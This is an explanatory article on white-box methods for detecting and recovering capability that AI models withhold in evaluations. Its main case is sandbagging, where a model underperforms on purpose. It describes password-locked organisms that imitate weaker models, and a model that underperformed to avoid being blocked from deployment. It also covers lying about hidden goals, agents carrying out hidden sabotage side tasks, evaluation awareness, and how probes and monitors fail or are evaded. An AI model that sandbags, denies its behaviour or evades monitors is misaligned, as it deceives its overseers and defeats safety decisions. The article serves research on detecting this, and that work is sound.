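# White-box methods as a complement to behavioural capability evaluations

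## Capability scores, withheld performance and access to model internals

A capability evaluation estimates what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as solve a computer security challenge or answer expert questions in biology. Most are behavioural, or "black-box", tests, in which the evaluator sets a task and grades the model's output, including any reasoning text it writes. White-box methods read or change the numbers that the model computes internally. Researchers have developed them partly because a behavioural score can understate what a model can do, and a developer who relies on a score that is too low may release the model with too few safeguards.

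### How a score leads to a decision

Evaluators can seldom test a dangerous capability from end to end, for reasons of ethics or cost, so they use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, defines a dangerous capability evaluation as a measurement on such tasks. The tasks should give strong evidence of where a model stands relative to a threshold, the level of capability that enables severe harm. Developers also cannot run the tests constantly, so they set the pass mark below the threshold as a safety buffer.

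Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes how the company uses capability scores to make decisions about its models. Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests, compares the scores with preset "indicative thresholds", and reports the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for slower and costlier evidence, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. If the automated scores stay under the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. OpenAI has since said that it is rewriting the document, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite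 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI applied the framework to its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. In August, Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had confirmed the Critical rating by the model's release on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Astra as the company's first model at that level, able with the right tools to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI based this rating on what Astra did, whereas a decision to add no safeguards is based on what a model failed to do.

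### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

When a model exploits a vulnerability in a test, the evaluator knows that it can do so. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe such results as lower bounds on what the system can do. They argue that evaluations cannot set upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when a model has reached its best performance. A model that fails a test might pass it with more training, better tools or a different prompt.

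Developers nonetheless need upper bounds on what a model can do. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and one common form is the inability argument. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this as the claim that a system could not perform certain tasks even if nobody tried to stop it. Developers usually support this claim with low scores. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works out the argument in detail for cyberattacks and notes that the testing behind it can go wrong if evaluators draw out the model's ability poorly or if the model hides it.

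One response is to accept the weakness and allow for it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that policymakers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins, and OpenAI likewise regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". This is sensible, but a margin protects only if it is at least as wide as the gap between the score and the true capability. The score does not measure that gap, whose size depends on why the model failed.

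### Four causes of the same score

Suppose that a developer tests four models on 100 security challenges and has decided that a score of 60% will trigger extra safeguards. Each model solves 40. (The numbers are invented.)

| Model | Cause of the low score | What happens on the 60 failures | Challenges it could solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Incapacity | It lacks the skill for all 60 | 40 |
| B | Under-elicitation | 35 need a tool that the test does not supply; 25 are beyond it | 75 |
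| C | Refusal | It declines 35 that it could solve; 25 are beyond it | 75 |
| D | Sandbagging | It gives wrong answers to 35 that it could solve; 25 are beyond it | 75 |

The rule exempts all four models from extra safeguards, and for three of them the exemption is a mistake.

Model B's problem is under-elicitation, a performance shortfall with an innocent cause such as a poor prompt or a missing tool. Elicitation is any technique meant to bring out a model's full performance. Shortfalls of this kind are ordinary and can be very large. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a class of memory error, in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. Project Naptime then put the same model in a better scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several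 attempts.

Model C is easier to diagnose because a refusal is usually visible in the transcript. OpenAI deals with refusals by testing a version of the model that almost never declines on safety grounds. But Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against refusals may remove only the explicit ones and leave hidden underperformance, which would turn model C into model D.

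Sandbagging is deliberate or trained-in performance below a model's true capability on an evaluation. It does not require a scheming model. Taylor and colleagues list other routes: a developer may try to erase dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or a malicious developer may train a model to fail the tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous capability from holding back effort on safety work such as security review. Hiding a capability does harm by making the evaluation score misleading, while holding back effort does harm through the poor work itself.

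Model D's transcripts can look like model A's. Taylor and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller one unless a password appeared in its input. One test question, from a task Cedar had never been trained on, listed some furniture and instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. With the password, Cedar reasoned correctly to 11. Without it, Cedar wrote a numbered list that gave the five trombones a single entry, and answered 8. The small model made a similar list and answered 6. Nothing in Cedar's wrong answer shows that the model was withholding performance.

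*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that calling a low score sandbagging requires comparing it with the model's true capability, which may be unknown. To get around this, the paper's experiment first asks the model harmless questions plainly and keeps only those it answers correctly. It then repeats these questions under a note announcing a dangerous-capability evaluation, so any new failures are on questions the model can answer. The method depends on the model doing its best when asked plainly, so it would not detect a model that held back in both conditions.

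*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint, states the problem as a theorem. Let P(s) be what an agent perceives of an input s. The agent's reply depends on s only through P(s), so if P(s) = P(t), it must answer s and t alike. If a model cannot distinguish two inputs that its evaluator can, it gives one answer where the evaluator expects two, and a thorough test exposes this. A model that draws finer distinctions than its evaluator can ignore the extra detail and answer as a coarser model would. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on the model's ability to distinguish inputs, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates. If a more discerning model copies a weaker one exactly, no behavioural test can tell them apart.

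That last result is close to a truism, since a grader who sees only outputs cannot tell apart two systems with identical outputs. It is still useful because it implies that pressing the model harder by behavioural means does not help against an exact copy. The theorem is also narrow. It assumes that the model always gives the same reply to the same input and carries no memory between questions, and it concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but does not guarantee it. Real imitations are also likely to be inexact, as when Cedar answered 8 where its template answered 6.

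Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by taking a conservative upper bound from the results in which the model did not sandbag. Both responses require evaluators to be able to tell when the model is holding back.

### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, using the previous layer's vectors for that token and the tokens before it. These vectors are the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

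The weights are the numbers that determine a model's computation, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets them through small adjustments guided by gradients, which measure how a change in each weight would affect the model's error. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Fine-tuning changes the weights again through further training, usually on a small set of examples.

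Cedar shows why the activations might help. The same weights produced 11 in one case and 8 in the other, so the activations must have differed in a way that determined the answer. A model that is simply weak has no mechanism that switches its performance like this. Experiments would need to test whether an evaluator can find that mechanism without the password.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a coefficient from w, adds up the products and adds a constant b, giving the score w · h + b. Researchers collect activations from known cases, such as honest and deceptive answers, and choose w and b so that one group scores high and the other low. They then use the probe to score new cases. Mahran also notes that getting the same reading for two different internal states does not prove that the model fails to distinguish them.

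Other methods alter the model's computation. Activation steering replaces an activation vector h with h + αv while the model runs, where v is a direction that researchers associate with some behaviour and α sets the strength. Researchers can also remove the direction from the activations. Noise injection, or fuzzing, adds random numbers to the weights or activations. Researchers hope this will disrupt the withholding more than the underlying skill, and so raise the score.

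Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to rebuild the activation h as a sum of a few features from a large set, each with its own direction. They then try to name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and some features have a recognisable meaning. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer plain-language questions about the first model's activations. All these methods need more access than sending prompts and reading replies, though how much more varies by method.

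Researchers need cases with a known answer to test whether any of these methods works, so they build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. The usual organism for sandbagging is a password-locked model, such as Cedar, which underperforms unless a trigger is present. Its makers can use the trigger to measure how much performance it withholds. Researchers have tested noise, steering and fine-tuning on password-locked models, but Taylor and colleagues caution that a trained-in lock may be easier to break than a strategy that a model arrives at by itself.

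Many of these experiments report a detector's quality as an AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, ten sandbagging answers and ten honest ones make 100 pairs. If a probe scores the sandbagging answer higher in 90 of them, its AUROC is 0.9. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only ranking, an evaluator must still choose the score at which to raise an alarm, and a cut-off that suits one set of tasks may produce many false alarms on another.

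### Three questions, and the limits of written reasoning

Evaluators use white-box methods to investigate whether a model is withholding performance, what information it contains but does not output, and whether it represents the task as a test.

Knowing whether a model is holding back would distinguish model D from model A, but it might not reveal how much D withholds. Evidence of unstated knowledge can show part of this. If a model gets a question wrong but its activations carry the right answer, ignorance did not cause the failure. Knowing an answer, however, takes less capability than carrying out a long task. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its current task is a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some frontier systems can recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, which makes the results less trustworthy.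 Awareness does not prove sandbagging, since a model may recognise a test and still do its best. A password-locked model can also underperform without recognising that it is being tested.

The chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they reply, can reveal when a model is underperforming on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. OpenAI writes in the Astra system card that it is hard to tell intentional poor performance from a lack of capability by actions alone, and that the chain of thought can help.

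Reading a model's chain of thought helps only when the model writes down the relevant reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* warns that a chain of thought may be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect the process that produced the answer, and that sandbagging may look like honest error even when the full text is available. The institute also searched transcripts of its past tests for reasoning about an intent to underperform and found none. It thinks undetected sandbagging in those tests is unlikely but cannot rule it out. Underperformance that comes from training, as in Cedar, can occur without a written plan.

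Counts of evaluation awareness have the same limitation. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with simulated tools, it found signs of awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only verbalised awareness, so they exclude any run in which the model recognised the test but did not say so in its reasoning.

How far written reasoning can be trusted also varies between models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI based this finding largely on tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring.

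## Linear probes for deliberate underperformance

A linear probe might detect a deliberate mistake even when the model's written reasoning reads like an honest failure. Most of the probes tried on sandbagging are deception probes. Researchers train them on examples of lying in general, assuming that a model's internal state is much the same when it gives a wrong answer on purpose as when it lies.

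### Building a probe

The researcher starts with pairs of texts that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible. *White Box Control at UK AISI* (Bloom and Cooney, 2025), a research update from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a method from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. One text contains an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, followed by a true statement as the model's reply. In the matching text, the instruction is to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the reply is a false statement. Researchers call such data "off-policy" because the model under study did not write the replies. Off-policy data is easy to produce and its labels are certain, but processing a supplied falsehood may not put a model in the same state as deciding to deceive.

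The researcher then runs the model on each text and records the activations at one layer. The choice of layer affects the probe's accuracy. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six small models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained probes at each layer. In the early layers the probes did little better than guessing. They were most accurate about two-thirds of the way through the model and slightly less accurate after that.

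The next step is to find a direction w that separates the two groups of activations. The simplest choice is the difference of means, w = μ_D − μ_H, where μ_D is the average of the dishonest activations and μ_H the average of the honest ones. The score of a new activation h is then w · h. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compares several kinds of deception probe and uses this one as a baseline, next to logistic regression, which fits a probability:

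P(dishonest | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The software adjusts w and b until the dishonest examples get probabilities near 1 and the honest ones near 0. Logistic regression can give little weight to a number that varies widely within both groups, whereas the difference of means ignores that variation. But logistic regression is also more prone to overfitting. When each activation holds thousands of numbers and there are only a few hundred examples, many directions will separate the training data perfectly by accident. Researchers therefore usually penalize large values of w, as Bloom and Cooney do.

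Real activations are too long to print, so this invented example uses activations with only two numbers. The mean of two honest training examples is (1, 3) and the mean of two dishonest ones is (3, 2), so w = (3, 2) − (1, 3) = (2, −1).

| Training example | Activation h | Score w · h |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 3) | −3 |
| Honest | (2, 3) | 1 |
| Dishonest | (3, 1) | 5 |
| Dishonest | (3, 3) | 3 |

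The probe scores each token in a model's answer. If a new answer has three tokens with activations (2, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 2), their scores are 3, 6 and 0. The researcher must combine these into one score for the whole answer, usually the mean (3) or the maximum (6). The mean can dilute a lie that occupies a few tokens of a long transcript, while the maximum can produce a false alarm from a single odd token.

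Finally, the evaluator needs a threshold above which an answer counts as suspicious. An evaluator who suspects a new model of sandbagging has no confirmed examples from that model to set the threshold with. Evaluators usually score replies from ordinary conversations, in which nobody expects deception, and set the threshold so that only 1% of those replies exceed it. If 10 of 1,000 ordinary replies score above 2.5, the threshold is 2.5, and the three-token answer above, with a mean score of 3, counts as suspicious.

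This assumes that honest work on the evaluation gets similar probe scores to honest conversation. Suppose honest attempts at a security challenge score 2.8, because they are full of error messages and failed guesses, and deliberate failures score 4. The probe scores every deliberate failure above every honest attempt, so its AUROC is 1, but a threshold of 2.5 still flags every honest attempt.

### Results on prompted deception and sandbagging

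Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research tested this method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained probes on simple pairs of factual statements, then applied them to more realistic cases, including insider trading and sandbagging. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the reported detection rate was at least 96%.

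In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the study and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate fell to 73.2%, which means the probe misses roughly one deceptive response in four. The original figure implied at most one in 25. A threshold error does not affect AUROC, so the correction does not change the finding that the probe ranks deceptive responses above honest ones.

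Bloom and Cooney's update applied the same kind of probe to capability evaluations. The institute's team told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to imitate a much weaker model as subtly as it could. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions on subjects including science and computer security, plus a set of school mathematics problems. The team counted an answer as sandbagging only if Llama got the question right under a normal prompt and wrong under the sandbagging prompt. The probe detected sandbagging very well across these tests. A second language model, which read the transcripts without seeing the sandbagging prompt, did worse, especially on tasks that Llama found hard even when it was trying.

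That second model seemed to solve the easy questions itself and treat wrong answers as suspicious. Bloom and Cooney point out that this would not help with the tasks that matter most to evaluators, which are those that earlier models could not do, because a trusted older model could not work out the right answers.

The team then tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in a harder setting of 78 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model uses programming tools to find a hidden string. The subtle prompt no longer produced consistent sandbagging, so the team used a blunt one that told the model to do every task very badly. Accuracy fell from 46% to 26%. The text-reading monitor reached an AUROC of 0.74, while the probe reached 0.97 using the average of the token scores and 0.99 using the maximum. With a threshold set on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary chat data, the maximum score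 caught 88% of the sandbagging transcripts and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones.

These are good figures, but they come from a sample with just 17 sandbagging transcripts. The 88% represents 15 of those 17, and a standard 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 66% to 97%. Bloom and Cooney also describe their use of the chat threshold on this task as "relatively unprincipled" and say the result is sensitive to how they set it.

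Some false alarms had understandable causes. The probe's score rose when the model, after many failed attempts, wrote code that was unlikely to work. It also rose when the transcript mentioned a file that someone had "incorrectly redacted". The AI Security Institute attributes part of the decline to the complexity of the task, which led to more honest errors that the probe had trouble telling from deliberate ones.

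Task difficulty was only part of the explanation. The team also gave the 70-billion-parameter model simple multiple-choice questions, on which the sandbagging prompt worked at least as well as it had on the small model. The AUROC was 1, but the honest and sandbagging scores were much closer together than in the small model, and both had shifted so that a threshold of zero no longer separated them. An evaluator could have moved the threshold using examples of both kinds, but would not have those examples for an unknown model.

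Even when a probe's AUROC is high, a small change in the permitted false-positive rate can greatly change the share of deceptive transcripts it detects. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests probes on transcripts of AI agents, models that act through tools, and its probe for falsified statements has an AUROC of 0.979. That probe detects 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%.

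The consequences for an evaluation depend on how common sandbagging is. Suppose a model fails 1,000 tasks, 50 of them deliberately. A probe with the rates from the capture-the-flag test would flag 44 of the deliberate failures and 19 of the 950 honest ones, so about 30% of its alarms would be false. If the model never sandbagged, the probe would still flag 20 failures. A single alarm would not prove that a failure was deliberate, but an evaluator could learn something from the total, since 63 alarms is far more than 20. That inference requires the 2% false positive rate to hold for honest failures on this particular evaluation, which the evaluator cannot establish from chat data.

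### Models that learned to underperform in training

A model that learned to sandbag in training has no instruction to fail in its prompt, so its activations may differ from those of a model that was prompted to sandbag. Bloom and Cooney say they have no theory of why success in detecting prompted sandbagging should carry over to other kinds.

The institute's team fine-tuned four model organisms. Two were password-locked, so they underperformed by default, and two underperformed only when a trigger phrase appeared. In each pair, one model learned to behave as if it had received the sandbagging prompt, and the other learned to copy the answers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a much weaker model. The team trained a separate new probe on each organism.

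The probe worked well on the organism that combined a trigger phrase with prompt-like sandbagging, but less well on the models that imitated the weak model. The team had expected something like this. A model that learns from prompted sandbagging may reach the right answer, write "Oh wait" and argue itself into a wrong one, while a weak model's honest mistakes contain no such reversal. The password lock also reduced the probe's performance on prompt-like sandbagging, but not on weak-model imitation. At a threshold that allows few false alarms, detection was markedly worse than for prompted sandbagging. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues found that probes trained on prompted sandbagging did not work on Oak, one of their fine-tuned sandbaggers.

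Models trained to lie or underperform can also be unreliable test cases, because they may not believe that their answers are false. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. If training makes a model claim that the sky is green, the model may now believe it, or may produce the words as a reflex. Neither case is a lie under this definition, so a lie detector that does not flag the claim has made no mistake. Similarly, a sandbagging model that has learned to produce a weaker model's answers need not represent those answers as wrong. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

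They therefore built 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Each organism reasons openly about its hidden behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its reply. One type, Maths Sandbagger, underperforms on mathematics questions in English and answers normally in any other language. For comparison, the researchers also prompted 31 ordinary models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, to lie about trivia that they answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

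Across 31 models, every detector tended to do better on prompted lies when the model was more capable. This is the opposite of the institute's earlier result, which came from comparing one 8-billion-parameter model with one 70-billion-parameter model and so could not separate the effect of size from other differences between the two. Boxo and colleagues also found that accuracy rose with size, from chance in a 1.5-billion-parameter model to between 70% and 80% in models above 7 billion.

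Cooney and colleagues report that the median balanced accuracy of detectors that read activations or output probabilities fell from between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies to between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained organisms. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's success rates on lies and on honest statements, and chance is 0.5. The Apollo-style probe was close to chance on the trained organisms. The best of these detectors was a probe that the researchers had trained on the model's answers to follow-up questions about whether it had lied. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected organisms whose beliefs showed in that text.

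### Training probes on far more data

The poor transfer in these experiments might reflect a basic limit of probes or result from training them on a small set of artificial statements. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) pursue the second explanation in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, balanced between transcripts with and without a "knowing falsehood", meaning a statement that contradicts what the model believes. The label can usually be determined from the transcript itself, for example when a tool reports one result and the assistant then claims another.

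About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an extra exchange added at the end. After the assistant has answered a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies yes or no. The reply is a lie if it is "no" after a truthful answer or "yes" after a false one, so the probe cannot succeed by learning that one reply is always the lie.

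Hollinsworth and colleagues use a related method when they apply the probe. They insert a confession and a denial in turn as the reply to a follow-up question, then subtract the probe's score for the confession from its score for the denial. If the subject of the conversation raises both scores equally, the subtraction removes its effect. This addresses one of the problems with the chat threshold, because it compares two versions of the same transcript.

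The researchers tested four probe designs, all of which read six layers. One averages the outputs of ordinary linear probes. The other three are more elaborate, and the largest is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, on which the two designs that read many tokens reached 0.98 and the linear one reached 0.89. Adding training data improved the results up to the full dataset.

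| Test | What the probe has to tell apart | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 agent runs | Steps towards a hidden side task and other steps | 0.987 |
| BashArena, 3,140 agent runs | Steps towards a hidden side task and other steps | 0.980 |
| Politically sensitive questions | False and truthful answers | 0.98 or more, except on the smallest model |
| Five organisms with hidden goals | Denials of a real goal and of an absent one | 0.904 to 0.997 |
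| Two organisms with a secret belief about the user's gender | Denials of a real goal and of an absent one | 0.81 and 0.83 |
| Maths Sandbagger | Denials of a real goal and of an absent one | 0.63 |

In the agent tests, the best text monitors given the model's actions but not its reasoning came close to the probes, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. On one large Qwen model, the best probe detected 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers used the test data to choose the threshold for that rate, so the comparison shows what the detectors could achieve with ideal calibration, whereas an evaluator would have to set the threshold in advance.

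The agent tests involve sabotage, where a model carries out a hidden task, but a sandbagging model deliberately fails an assigned one. Another experiment is closer to sandbagging. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that pushed it towards a different answer. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and scored the activations on each possible reply. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was near its maximum. Sandbagging on a question has the same structure, since the model gives one answer when left alone and another under pressure.

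Maths Sandbagger is the only organism in the table that holds back a capability, and it gave the worst result. The test measures whether the probe can detect the model falsely denying that it underperforms, not whether it can detect the wrong answers themselves. When the researchers put an example of the underperformance into the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not believe that it underperforms when asked. If they are right, the probe worked correctly but would still not have alerted an evaluator to the underperformance.

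An organism called Bird Labs shows the same limit more clearly. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, states whether the user is a business customer or on a free plan. With business customers, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of those denials at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 2% when the model gave the same denial under a system prompt describing a free user. A model that sandbags only in certain contexts might likewise pass an interview held outside those contexts.

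An evaluator may not always need the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model assigned to confessing and to denying. This comparison, which requires output probabilities but no activations, had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the transformer-based probe.

### What a high score can reflect

A probe finds whatever best separates its training examples, and deceptive examples usually differ from honest ones in several ways, including their text. A model prompted to sandbag may write that it intends to fail, and the activations at those words will reflect their meaning. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2025) tested whether probes rely on such text in *Linear Probes Rely on Textual Evidence*. Soopal and colleagues report that the AUROC of the paper's sandbagging probes fell from 0.94 to 0.57, close to chance, on model organisms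 that never state their intent. A probe that depends on written intent adds little to a monitor that reads the same words.

The probe in *AgentDecept* uses activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processes transcripts of what a different model, Gemini, had done. GLM had no access to Gemini's internal state, so the AUROC of 0.979 must depend on what the transcripts contain and how GLM interprets them. This can be useful for monitoring, but it is not evidence that a probe can detect an intention that the model left unwritten.

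A probe could also be responding to the prompt, since the activations for an answer reflect any earlier instruction to sandbag. A commenter on Bloom and Cooney's update argued that it would be hard to tell whether a probe detects reasoning about sandbagging or only the instruction. An author replied that the probe probably tracks an intention to say wrong things, but conceded that the instruction may raise the scores. Apollo Research had found elevated scores for both honest and deceptive answers in a dataset with sandbagging instructions. The author proposed training a model to ignore the instruction, then checking whether the probe still gave high scores when the model answered honestly.

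Some results in *Telling FIBS* are hard to explain if the probes detect only the text or the instructions. In the agent tests, the steps labelled innocent include those an agent took after it received the instruction for its side task but before it began the task. A probe that detected only the instruction would flag these steps too. The researchers also compared two model organisms that deny having the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully, and removed the reasoning so that the transcripts had the same form. The transformer-based probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. So probes can pick up information that is not in the text, at least when they are trained on varied data and the model represents its statement as false.

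A probe may also mistake falsehood for deception. In the Apollo recipe's training pairs, every dishonest reply is false and every honest reply is true, so a probe that detects falsehood would fit them perfectly. Bloom and Cooney saw signs of this in their fine-tuned model organisms. Probe scores sometimes rose in an honest answer while the model explained why an option was incorrect. In one sandbagging answer, the probe did not flag the model's false conclusion when the model stated it. They speculate that by then the model was relying on its own corrupted reasoning and no longer represented the conclusion as false.

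Capability evaluators have to tell deliberate errors from honest ones, so a probe that detects only wrong answers is not enough. Many validation tests do not compare the two kinds of error. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers told a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to give deceptive answers to mathematics problems. The model sometimes complied and sometimes ignored the instruction. A probe reliably separated its deliberately wrong answers from its correct ones, but a probe for wrongness could have done the same. Steering along the probe's direction also changed the model's dishonest behaviour, so the direction affects the output, but this does not settle which property it represents. Bloom and Cooney's capture-the-flag test is small but more informative here, because its honest transcripts included many failures and the probe still ranked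 most of the deliberate failures higher.

Deception may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. After training a probe, Boxo and colleagues removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what remained. Removing the direction w replaces each activation h with h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w. In the worked example, with w = (2, −1), the dishonest activation (3, 1) becomes (1, 2), whose score is 0. If deception occupied only one direction, the next probe could only guess, but they found about 20 usable directions in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in some larger ones. Two probes could therefore score equally well on the training data by relying on different cues, then disagree about a new case.

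This is one reason why probes transfer poorly. Another is that a probe is specific to the model it was trained on. Activations in another model may have a different length, and even where the lengths match, training gives the individual numbers different roles. An evaluator can reuse the training texts but has to record new activations and fit a new w. The threshold does not carry over either, as the shift in scores between the two Llama models shows. A training method that worked on one model may also not work on the next. Cooney and colleagues cite earlier work in which Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

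Probes trained on fine-tuned model organisms may detect the fine-tuning rather than the sandbagging. Soopal and colleagues found that probes trained to distinguish a sandbagging fine-tune from the original model also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of the examples from two harmless fine-tunes. Researchers have also trained models to evade probes, so a low score alone cannot rule out sandbagging.

### Comparing a suspect model with a reference

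All the probes above need labelled examples of dishonesty. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose a detector that needs none. The evaluator takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. Training minimises the average, over those prompts, of

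Σ_l ‖ h_l^ref(x) − h_l^sus(x) ‖²,

where h_l^ref(x) and h_l^sus(x) are the two models' activations at layer l for the last token of prompt x. The reference model thereby learns how the suspect processes everyday requests. If the suspect does something unusual only in rare circumstances, the ordinary prompts contain few examples of it and the reference does not learn it. The evaluator then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and looks for those on which they still disagree. One score adds up the distances between the activations across layers, and another adds up the differences in angle.

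Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. One was a password-locked version of Gemma-2, which answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the password is present. They measured success with nDCG, which is higher when relevant groups rank near the top and equals 1 when the order is perfect. The distance score reached 0.94 and the angle score 0.87, while random ordering would average 0.17. A group of multiple-choice questions without the password was more than 11 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts on both scores. The evaluator would not need to guess the password or let the model answer.

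An evaluator can apply this method to capability evaluations by including questions similar to the test's among the prompts. If the suspect model processes those questions in a way that the reference model cannot reproduce, the evaluator has reason to investigate before trusting the score. The method only ranks prompts, so a person must still work out what the disagreement means. It does not estimate how much performance the model withholds.

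The method also depends on having a clean model to start from. A developer testing a new frontier model might have only its own earlier models as references, and these could share the behaviour. The method would also miss sandbagging that occurs on ordinary prompts as well, because the reference would learn it too. The suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and none of them writes long chains of thought. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

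A large disagreement can also have a harmless cause. One of the 12 suspects had learned to cheat on automatically graded programming tasks, and the detector ranked the relevant group of prompts first. But almost all of that model's extra training was on graded tasks, and Haselhorst and colleagues accept that they cannot easily separate a disposition to cheat from the effect of training in that area. The same doubt applies to the Gemma-2 result. The other suspects show that multiple-choice questions do not stand out in every model, but none of them is a harmless model with extra training on multiple-choice questions. Testing such a model would show whether the detector had found sandbagging or only fine-tuning.

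## Recovering withheld performance with noise, steering and fine-tuning

A detector can give an evaluator reason to doubt a low score, but it does not provide a better one. Evaluators can look for one by altering the model's computation while it runs, or by training it further, until it performs better. The methods differ mainly in what the evaluator needs beforehand: examples of good work, a record of the model behaving honestly, or neither.

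### Recovered performance as evidence

An evaluator who acts on a probe's alarm has to assume that the probe responds to deception and that its threshold suits the task. A correct answer to a hard question requires fewer assumptions, because a model can seldom produce one without the capability. The answer is also evidence of the capability whatever caused the earlier failure. In the invented example of four models with the same low score, suppose an intervention raises model D's score from 40 to 75. That is above the developer's trigger of 60, so model D now needs extra safeguards, whether it had been sandbagging, refusing or missing a tool.

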